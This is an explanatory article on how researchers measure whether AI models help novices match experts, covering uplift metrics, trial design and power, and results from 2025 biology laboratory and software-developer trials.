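# Testing whether AI systems can be used without domain expertise

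## What does it mean for a model to be usable without domain knowledge?

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that answers questions and writes documents and code. People call it an agent when it uses other software to carry out tasks with many steps. Developers, users and commentators often say that these systems let people without training do expert work. Researchers test that claim by giving the same tasks to people with and without domain expertise (knowledge of a task's subject) and measuring how well each group does with and without a model.

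The claim comes in many versions. *AI is the great equalizer*, an opinion column in The Jerusalem Post, says that knowledge which once took a career to acquire is "now a conversation away". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that the expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws has "dropped dramatically". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a "genius in everyone's pocket" could do the same in biology, giving an untrained person abilities that now require a doctorate.

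Support for such claims often comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which a tester puts straight to the model without involving a novice. Whoever wrote the questions has already decided what to ask and which facts to include, and whoever marks the answers has the key. A novice with a real problem has to make those decisions and judge the model's answer without a key. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework for experiments that give some people a model and others none, states that a high benchmark score does not imply that the model's users will do better on real tasks.

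Two experiments with novices show that a model's benchmark score and the score of a person using it are separate measurements. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little or no biology background access to several leading models of 2025. These novices scored 25.3% on a molecular biology test, while a model that received the questions directly scored 49.2%. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, chose models for their results on biology benchmarks and gave them to 77 novices in a working laboratory, while 76 others had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. Those models are now old, and stronger ones may well help more,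 but how well people do with any model still has to be measured directly.

### Usable by whom, and for what

Whether something is "usable" depends on who is using it, for what purpose and in what context. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which ISO confirmed as current in 2023, defines usability as the extent to which "specified users" can achieve "specified goals" with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a "specified context of use". The context includes the tasks, the resources, and the technical and social surroundings. ISO adds that usability "is not an attribute of a product".

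Whether a model is usable without domain expertise depends on the users, the task and the working conditions. First-year law students might be able to use a model to draft a standard lease in two hours without a lawyer's help, but the same students might be unable to draft a merger agreement with it. A claim that a model is usable without expertise can be tested only if it specifies the users, the task and the conditions.

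The ISO definition of effectiveness includes both accuracy and completeness, and work done with a language model can be strong on one and weak on the other. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals spent 30 minutes on the same data-science assignment with the same agent. The novices' work was more complete than the experts' by about 15 points, but somewhat less valid (50% against 59%). Grading only for completeness would have suggested that the novices did better, though with 20 people neither difference is firm.

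### Five scores

Once the task and the conditions are fixed, five scores describe how people and model perform:

- Novice alone: people with little or no domain expertise in the task, working without a model. They usually keep web search and other ordinary tools.
- Novice with model: similar people on the same tasks, with the model.
- Expert alone: domain experts without a model. This is the usual expert baseline, and it means little unless the study states how much time the experts had and which tools.
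- Expert with model: domain experts using the same model as the novices.
- Model alone: the model gets the whole task directly, with no user in between. The figure depends on which model it describes, and on whether it gives the chance that one attempt succeeds (pass@1) or that at least one of k attempts does (pass@k).

The other measures are differences between scores. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than similar people do without it. Return to expertise is how much better experts do than novices when both use the same model. The interaction gap is the model's score on its own minus the score of people using it. Statements that a model "brings novices to expert level" compare novices using the model with unaided experts.

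Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute associates it with bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next, which involves no human users.

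Suppose that novices succeed at 10% of a set of tasks alone and 50% with a model. Experts succeed at 55% alone and 80% with the model, and the model alone succeeds at 65%. The table shows these invented figures beside real ones from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a multiple-answer biology test. Four of the five real scores come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Quantity, in percentage points | Invented example | Pathogen test, Zhang and colleagues |
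|---|---|---|
| Uplift for novices | 50 − 10 = 40 | 41.3 − 10.4 = 30.9 |
| Novice with model against unaided expert | 50 − 55 = −5 | 41.3 − 31.0 = 10.3 |
| Return to expertise | 80 − 50 = 30 | unknown |
| Interaction gap for novices | 65 − 50 = 15 | 41.1 − 41.3 = −0.2 |

In the invented case, a press release could truthfully state that the model makes novices five times as successful and brings them within five points of experts. Expertise still adds 30 points when both groups have the model, since an expert with it scores 80%. A reader might miss this because the press release compares novices who have the model with experts who don't. Outside a study, experts seldom have a reason to work without it.

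Where do the 30 points come from? Without the model, experts lead novices by 45 points (55 − 10). The model then adds 25 points for experts and 40 for novices:

return to expertise = 45 + 25 − 40 = 30

The model has narrowed the experts' original 45-point lead by a third. To close it entirely, the model would have to raise novices' scores by 45 points more than it raises experts' scores. So we can't tell from the novices' gain alone, however large, whether expertise still helps. Someone also has to measure how experts perform with the model.

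A model's own benchmark score, whether 65% or 95%, is compatible with any return to expertise. Here, novices score 15 points below the model's 65% and experts score 15 points above it, which again makes a difference of 30 points. With the same novice and expert scores, the difference would be 30 points whatever the model scored alone, because the model's score cancels out.

The real column is missing a value for the same reason. Novices with models beat the experts by about 10 points, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question and could not use a language model, so their score with one is unknown. The interaction gap is roughly zero when measured against 41.1%, the average over several models, and would be larger against the best of them.

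An interaction gap can also be negative, meaning that people using the model do better than the model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants had come across questions from the test posted in full online, which weakens this result.

### Three claims that people run together

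People who say that a task no longer requires expertise may mean that novices with a model match unaided experts. In the invented example, this is nearly true. Official documents often leave it unclear whether they intend this comparison. Many capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer or government expects extra precautions, refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that these thresholds don't specify whether the humans in the comparison have AI assistance.

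A much stronger claim is that experts do no better than novices when both use the model. This requires a return to expertise near zero, compared with 30 points in the invented example. The tasks must also be hard enough to reveal a difference, because if both groups score 98%, the questions may have been easy. Even equal scores would not mean that novices had reached expert level. If everyone copies the model's answer, both groups could score 40% on a task where experts working without the model score 55%.

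Another claim is that nobody needs an expert to check the result. None of the five scores measures this directly. If the invented novices get 50 of 100 answers right with a model, they score 50% whether or not they can tell which answers are wrong. If they can tell, they can throw out the wrong answers or pay an expert to redo those 50 tasks. If they can't, either an expert has to check all 100 answers or someone acts on a wrong answer half the time.

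People without domain knowledge may not notice errors in the work they do with AI. ISO notes in its definition of a use error that users may be unaware that one has occurred. In Ma and colleagues' data-science assignment, the agent tended to construct the outcome to be predicted from the same data it then used to predict it, which produces high but meaningless accuracy figures. No novice recognised this circularity in their own work, and only two of the experts did. Mohammad Hossein Jarrahi (2026) argues in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?* that AI has made knowledge easier to produce but not easier to understand and verify.

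That argument probably depends on the task. A novice who asks for a program to rename a thousand files can look at the files afterwards to see whether the program worked. Tasks like this may not need an expert to check the result, even if novices fail at them more often than experts do.

### Domain expertise, prompting skill and job title

Prompting skill is skill in instructing a model and following up on its answers, whatever the subject. It is separate from domain knowledge. For example, a chemist may never have used a chatbot. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to define participants both as novice or expert practitioners and as "AI-naive" or "AI-literate" users. This matters for measuring the return to expertise because, if the experts in a study are also the more practised AI users, their lead over the novices could come from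 either their domain knowledge or their prompting skill.

Experimenters have dealt with this unevenly. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training in using language models before dividing them into groups. Zhang and colleagues recruited novices in biology, but some had experience evaluating language models and writing prompts for them. Their results may therefore overstate what a newcomer to both biology and AI would achieve.

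The two skills are also hard to separate in practice, because knowing a subject helps a person ask about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) treats domain knowledge and AI literacy as separate user characteristics, but describes domain knowledge as critical both for writing meaningful prompts and for evaluating the responses. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and used a model to rate each user's expertise from the transcript, based partly on how precisely the user framed instructions. A good prompter might do that well in any subject, so the ratings may partly reflect prompting skill.

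Job title is a poor stand-in for domain expertise. In Anthropic's example, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used Python, but who states exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong, is an expert at that task. In the usage data, people in software occupations reached verified success (an apparent success backed by evidence such as passing tests) in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. The difference was larger when all sessions were grouped by rated expertise, with rates of 15% for novices and 28 to 33% for people rated intermediate or above.

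Ma and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they recruited by job role and then found the roles too coarse to use. Of the eight people whose survey answers placed them among the experts in data science, five were data scientists, two were product managers and one was a software engineer. Both product managers scored higher than four of the five data scientists. The scores are self-ratings that include how often a person does such work with AI, so they also partly reflect experience with the tools.

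The significance of a success story depends partly on who the non-experts were. For example, Anthropic reports that some of its own engineers, who had no formal security training, have obtained expert security work from one of its models overnight.

### Advice, work and misuse

Someone with a worrying symptom or a threatening letter from a landlord often has no expert to ask. A model's usefulness to them depends on how much more it helps than a web search and whether they can recognise a bad answer, since nobody else will check it.

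An employer has more reason to care how much expertise improves a person's results with the model, because any two job candidates could both have access to it. Anthropic concludes from its usage data that people with a working grasp of a subject get most of the benefit and that deep specialisation adds only a little. If that held outside coding, firms would still have to train people, though perhaps not for as long.

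Amodei argues that the few people with the skill to cause mass harm have rarely had the motive, and that a model which supplies the skill to anyone would give it to people who do. Amodei adds that people who already have the expertise may become able to do greater harm. Bruce Schneier writes in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a model by itself is likely to be weakest on specialised software, such as that in medical devices and industrial control systems, but that an attacker who knew the field could still use it as a "force multiplier". A safety team that tested only novices would miss the risk from experts using the model.

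## How is a test with novice and expert users designed?

Most experiments with novices and models are randomised controlled trials. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, called arms, for example one that works with a model and a control arm that works without one. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in talent and motivation, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in scores to the model.

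These trials are recent and mostly modest in size. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running trials with language models. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Nearly all compared people who had a model with people who didn't. A test of whether expertise still matters also has to compare novices with experts, so its designers must first decide who counts as each.

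### Who counts as a novice

The easiest way to find novices is to ask people what they know, as Ma and colleagues did in their survey of data-science experience. But people misjudge their own knowledge, which makes the groups look more alike than they are. In the invented example from the previous section, novices using the model succeed at 50% of tasks and experts at 80%. If a fifth of each group belongs in the other, the supposed novices score 56% and the supposed experts 74%, so the measured return to expertise falls from 30 points to 18.

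A screening test catches some of these errors, but it also changes who is in the study. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people an AI assistant for fraction problems, then took it away and tested everyone unaided. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for the control group. In a second experiment, the researchers used a pretest to exclude some people by ability, and the gap shrank from 16 points to 6, with scores of 71% and 77%. The pretest may not fully explain the smaller gap, because the researchers also changed what the control group saw on screen.

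Other researchers identify novices by their training or job. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had never worked in a biology laboratory. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* (Wiles, Krayer and colleagues) gave 573 management consultants data-science tasks outside their skills. People who work at a national laboratory or a consulting firm are probably better than most at following technical instructions and breaking a problem into parts, so these results may not apply to the general public.

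AI developers define novices more broadly in the safety frameworks that contain their capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counted anyone with a basic technical background relevant to the threat as a novice. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy referred to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science and engineering degrees. Someone with a chemistry degree fits both descriptions but would be too qualified for many novice trials.

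This mismatch can mislead in either direction. Complete beginners may fail with or without a model because they can't handle the equipment, while a chemistry graduate with the same model succeeds. Or the model may help the beginners a great deal by teaching them things the graduate already knew. A company testing whether its model has crossed such a threshold should therefore recruit the people the threshold describes.

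### What the control group may use

Researchers usually let the control group search the web, because few people work without outside help. RAND's 2024 trial of attack planning, for example, compared teams that had only web access with teams that had both the web and a language model. A control group with no outside help would show how much the model adds to a person's memory.

An "internet only" condition has become harder to enforce because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a control group with an ordinary browser gets some help from a language model. Researchers can block those answers, but then they are comparing the model with a web that most people no longer use. OpenAI's 2025 framework measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That baseline is clear but hard to recreate with participants who have used chatbots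 for years.

A control group may also use an older model. The trial then measures what people gain from using the newer model instead, which may be what a developer deciding on a release most wants to know. It doesn't show how much either model helps compared with using no model.

The control group's software matters too. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, only the people with the assistant had a sidebar. In the second, the control group got a matching sidebar, so the layout could no longer explain the difference between the groups.

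Researchers should keep the model unchanged until the trial ends. Companies update models, safety filters and settings without consulting them, and if this happens partway through, the result is an average over two different products. Paskov and colleagues list nine difficulties of such trials, and keeping the model fixed is the only one they consider specific to language models, with little precedent in earlier trials.

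### Same people or different people

In a between-subjects design, each person works in only one condition. In a within-subjects design, each person does some tasks with the model and others without it, so the researchers compare the same person's results in both conditions.

Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise. Suppose that scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, because some are abler than others, and that the same person's score varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in the measured uplift, is then:

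- between subjects, 50 people in each arm: √(2 × (20² + 15²) / 50) = 5 points
- within subjects, 50 people doing one task each way: √(2 × 15² / 50) = 3 points

The within-subjects trial is more precise than the between-subjects trial, even with half as many people. This makes it a good option for testing experts, who are expensive to recruit and differ a lot from one another.

Testing each novice both with and without the model can give misleading results, because novices learn. Someone who does the first task with a model may learn enough to do the second without it, which makes the model appear to help less than it did. Researchers can vary the order of the conditions, but that only balances the learning effect across participants. After a laboratory project that lasts weeks, a participant would no longer be a novice on the second attempt. Romero-Severson and colleagues, and Hong and colleagues,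 assigned each participant to only one condition.

### The two-by-two design

To find out whether a model narrows the gap between novices and experts, researchers need both kinds of people in both conditions. That makes four groups. Here they are with the invented success rates from the previous section:

| | Without the model | With the model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
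| Experts | 55% | 80% | 25 points |
| Experts' lead | 45 points | 30 points | |

Statisticians call the difference between the two gains the interaction term:

interaction = (50 − 10) − (80 − 55) = 15

A positive interaction means the model narrows the experts' lead. An interaction of zero means the model helps both groups equally, so the lead stays the same. If the interaction is negative, experts gain more and the lead grows.

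A trial large enough to show that a model helps novices can easily be far too small to show whether it helps them more than experts. This second effect, the interaction, is harder to measure because it combines the chance errors of four groups instead of two. Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the novices' 40-point uplift at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need only 6 or 7 people per arm. Detecting the 15-point interaction takes about 87 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 350 in all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter 0.5% level for new claims about the effects of AI, which would raise the total to about 590. A trial with 110 people, the median in Paskov and colleagues' sample, could reliably detect only interactions of about 27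 points or more.

OpenAI ran a test close to this design in 2024. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares past trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, 50 experts and 50 students used either GPT-4 and the web or the web alone. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, while students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, a difference of 0.63 between the two gains. These figures suggest that GPT-4 widened the gap between experts and students, but neither gain was statistically significant, GPT-4 is long out of date, and the students already knew some biology.

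Whether a model narrows the gap between novices and experts can depend on how the gap is measured. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15% and experts' from 50% to 70%. The experts' lead grows from 45 to 55 percentage points, but their success rate falls from ten times the novices' to less than five times. Both descriptions are correct, so researchers should choose one measure before they see the data.

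Researchers can randomly assign who gets the model, but they can't randomly assign expertise. Experts are usually older than novices and may have more or less practice with AI, and either difference could affect how much they gain from the model. Researchers can therefore attribute the uplift within each group to the model, but they can't be sure that expertise explains a difference in uplift between the groups.

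Measuring the return to expertise requires only the two groups that use the model. Adding the two unaided groups shows how large the experts' lead is without it.

### Training, time and pay

Researchers have to decide how much to teach participants about using AI. A trial without lessons measures what newcomers do today, while thorough lessons bring it closer to measuring what a determined person could achieve. Wiles and colleagues gave their consultants both access to ChatGPT and training in it, so their result reflects the combined effect. If only the group with the model gets lessons, and those lessons include general advice on planning or checking work, some of the measured uplift comes from the teaching rather than the model.

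A time limit can change the result as much as the model does. At Los Alamos, ten people tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein over three days. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with ChatGPT completed all three days, compared with one without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had done so. The model's apparent advantage halved, from 40 percentage points to 20, because the control group had more time to catch up.

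Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. If the experts earn their usual consulting rate and the novices get a gift card, part of the experts' lead may come from trying harder. Trials about misuse are also limited because a real attacker might be far more persistent than a paid volunteer. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that payment could imitate an attacker's motivation, but warn that it could also attract people who care mainly about the money.

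### Grading

Participants nearly always know whether they have been given a model, and those who expect it to help may try harder with it. The problem is worse when they have a stake in the result. In the trial that accompanies *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), the five participants, all co-authors of the study, tried to reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, with and without an AI agent. They acknowledge that their involvement may have biased the results, and they published detailed session logs so that others could check.

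Researchers can at least hide from graders which participants had the model by removing names and conditions from the work. This is less effective for written answers, since an experienced grader may recognise a chatbot's style. A physical measurement avoids this problem. At Los Alamos, researchers used a mass spectrometer to test whether a sample contained the protein, and found that one participant who had completed every step with ChatGPT had not made any.

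### Leakage and dropouts

People in the control group may use AI anyway. In a hypothetical test where novices score 10% without the model and 50% with it, the uplift is 40 points. If a fifth of the control group secretly used the model, the group's score would rise to 18% and the measured uplift would fall to 32 points.

Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the ChatGPT histories of weekly users with 712,930 submissions they had made to online studies. Of these workers, 68% had used AI on a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. Workers who used it were almost always paid, even where the instructions prohibited it. The low rate is reassuring for ordinary online surveys, but I expect it to be higher in a trial that asks novices to spend hours on something they don't understand.

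The temptation there is much stronger. Researchers can reduce it by watching participants work, as the Los Alamos team did. That team also kept participants apart so that they couldn't copy from each other.

Dropouts can distort a result even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose 100 people work without a model (the control group) and 100 work with one. In the control group, 20 succeed and 30 give up. In the other group, 40 succeed and 5 give up. The uplift is 20 percentage points if everyone is counted, but only about 14 if the dropouts are excluded, because most of them would have failed and the control group lost more of them. It is safer to count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to and to report how many people left each group.

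Helping participants who are stuck keeps them in the study, but it also obscures some of what the study is meant to measure. At Los Alamos, a specialist offered advice to anyone who couldn't continue. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that this help may partly explain the control group's fairly high success rate.

### Partial progress and preregistration

If almost nobody finishes a task, a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish a useless model from one that gets people most of the way. Researchers therefore also record how far each person got, but early failures can distort comparisons at later stages. On the second day at Los Alamos, three of five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of four without it. The control group's fifth member had failed on the first day. In a larger trial, such failures would leave only the most able members of the control group by the later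 stages, so the groups would no longer be comparable.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend splitting a task into independent stages. A participant who fails at one stage then receives what they need to start the next, so everyone attempts every stage and the researchers can see which ones the model helps with.

Measuring more outcomes also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent measures and a model that has no effect, the chance that at least one measure appears significant at the 5% level is 64%. Researchers guard against this by preregistering the trial, which means publishing the main outcome, how they will analyse it and how they will handle dropouts before they collect data. Wiles and colleagues preregistered their trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends that an independent party confirm that the plan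 was complete and dated before the data came in.

### When few people will work without AI

All of this depends on people agreeing to work without a model. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that many software developers are no longer willing to do so. In its within-subjects experiment, which began in August 2025, developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and contributed more than 800 tasks.

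Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. So the data lacked the tasks and people most likely to benefit from AI. METR's raw figures suggested that AI reduced working time by 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, with wide margins of error. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low.

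Assigning each participant to work either with or without AI for the entire study would stop participants from choosing tasks to suit the conditions. METR points out that this would also make recruitment harder, since some participants would have to give up AI throughout.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) reports a pilot of another approach, in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. They all had the same task, to speed up a script that trains a language model, and eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is about 1.8 times as fast.

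This design removes the main reason for refusing to take part, because nobody has to work without AI. METR chooses the task, so participants can't hold back the ones on which AI helps most. The outcome is also easy to grade, because a computer can time the script. Counting active human time helps with another problem from the earlier experiment, in which developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

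However, this design gives a narrower answer. The pilot involved one task, and the speed-up on another could be quite different. Like any trial whose control group uses an older model, it also doesn't measure how people perform unaided.

The same approach could test the role of expertise if both arms included novices and experts. Suppose novices succeed at 40% of tasks with an older model and 50% with a newer one, while experts go from 75% to 80%. The experts' lead has then fallen from 35 percentage points to 30. Researchers would learn how much expertise adds with each model, and whether that amount is shrinking, without asking anyone to give up AI.

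### Lessons from a large biology trial

Hong and colleagues' trial is one of the larger attempts to test people in a real laboratory. One of its organisers, writing for METR, drew five lessons from it.

The most basic problem is that such trials are too slow for commercial release schedules. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quicker benchmark tests are still a good guide. This would work only if companies can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once people have downloaded the model.

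Staffing the trial was a bigger obstacle than funding it. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap, which makes it easier to include both an older and a newer model.

The organiser also expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. This is a serious problem for the two-by-two design, because two of its four groups are made up of experts. The organiser recommends starting pilots now.

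A trial can also underestimate a model, because it measures the model together with the participants' skill at using it. In the biology trial, 40% of participants never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images and might have helped them find out what had gone wrong.

Finally, the organiser advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since good safeguards take months to build.

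### Rich description or statistical power?

Researchers disagree about what trials like these are for. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their pilot that pursuing statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, makes little sense in uplift studies. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They would rather have detailed records of what people do with a model, including where they make mistakes.

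In their early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A table of success rates would not have revealed this error, which suggests how to improve the model for honest users and where a safeguard might hinder dangerous ones. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, likewise found that the field values qualitative methods highly for explaining how harm comes about but seldom uses them.

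The argument for larger trials is that small ones can't distinguish a useful model from a useless one. If ChatGPT had made no difference at Los Alamos, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt about half the time. Even if all five had succeeded with ChatGPT and all five had failed without it, the result would not have met the 0.5% standard in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*.

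A null result, one that shows no clear difference, is especially easy to misread. A test with ten people could produce one even if the model greatly improved what novices can do. Hong and colleagues' null result is more informative because it comes from 153 people. Their data make it unlikely that the models raised completion of the core tasks by more than about 7 percentage points.

Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that a larger study is better, other things being equal, which narrows the disagreement. They want large trials to identify where models help, so that others can use the results to build quicker tests. They also offer a rule of thumb for sample size. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they would start with about 100 people using the model, to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. That sample is still rather small, since 100 people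 would have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success.

The number of participants a test needs depends on the claim. Ten closely watched volunteers may be enough to discover that a model misdescribes laboratory equipment. But supporting the claim that novices no longer need expertise requires enough novices and experts to measure how much their results differ.

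## Does a model let novices finish tasks they could not finish before?

Two trials bear on this question, one in a biology laboratory and one in cybersecurity, each with more than 150 people. In both, most novices failed at the hardest tasks with or without a model, and the models seemed to help most with getting started. Both trials used models from 2025.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial in the summer of 2025 for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and half had a background in a biological science. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, so they were fairly close to the novices that AI developers describe in their safety frameworks.

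Each participant had 39 sessions of four hours, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The control group could use the web, but AI tools were blocked. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

The main outcome was whether participants finished all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with models finished all three, as did five of the 76 without.

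| Task | Web only | With models | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
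| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Every interval in the table includes zero, so the trial did not establish that models helped or hurt on any of these outcomes. Active Site's plain-language summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, notes that one or two lucky participants can change the main result. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the better result.

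Many novices could already do one of the tasks without a model. More than half of the control group kept human cells alive over several generations using only the web, although people usually learn this from a mentor.

Growing cells is also the task with the strongest evidence that the models helped. Over the whole study, the group with models succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison leaves out the dropouts, and the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, so the evidence is only suggestive.

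Individual ability mattered a great deal. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, only 2 or 3% of each group would have done both. But 5 to 7% finished all three core tasks, so the successes were concentrated in the same few people. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success at growing cells, but prior experience of biology did not. The trial admitted only people with very little biology experience, so this result doesn't show that expertise is useless.

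The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, set the tasks separately and simplified some of them, so the nine people who finished did not show that they could run such a project alone.

### Further along, but not more often finished

Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the share of participants who had completed the step was higher in the model group. The exception was the last step of DNA assembly.

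Those 21 steps are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who never starts a task also misses every later step in it. The model group started tasks more often, which gave it an advantage at the later steps too. In DNA assembly, 22 people with models and 18 without reached an intermediate milestone, but 12 with models and 14 without finished. The models may have helped some weaker participants reach the milestone, where they then got stuck, though with numbers this small it could easily be luck.

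After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers analyzed all five tasks together, using the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others and allowing for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that having a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value is in that range. They estimated a probability of about 86% that models help at all.

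A 1.42-fold increase would raise a success rate of 15% to about 21%. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives a 1.32-fold increase, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, even though fewer people in the model group finished them. The estimate is above 1 because that group did better on most of the separate tasks. This is probably the best single summary of the trial, although the researchers did not preregister the analysis.

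### What could the trial have detected?

The main result is often quoted as though the models had made no difference. A standard approximation for comparing two success rates shows how large a difference the trial could have picked up:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, p₁ is the control group's completion rate and p₂ is the model group's. z₁ depends on the significance level and is 1.645 here because the trial tested only for an improvement, at the 5% level. z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

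With p₁ at 6.6%, the arm size comes out at 76 when p₂ is 20%:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80] / (0.20 − 0.066)² ≈ 76

A two-sided test, which could also detect harm, would use 1.96 instead of 1.645, and the model group would have needed a completion rate of about 22%. So models would have had to roughly triple the completion rate, with 15 or more people finishing instead of 4, before a trial of this size could be expected to detect the difference.

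From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. About 75 people per arm would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. With the lower completion rate they actually saw, they calculate a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%, but only a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12%, which would have been nearly double the observed rate.

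The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a doubling but excludes a tripling. Mid-2025 models probably did not transform what these novices could finish in eight weeks, but they may have helped to a useful degree or hindered slightly.

### What forecasters expected

Most people who study these risks had expected AI to help novices more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the result was known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions).

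| | Web only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists, median forecast | 30% | 40% |
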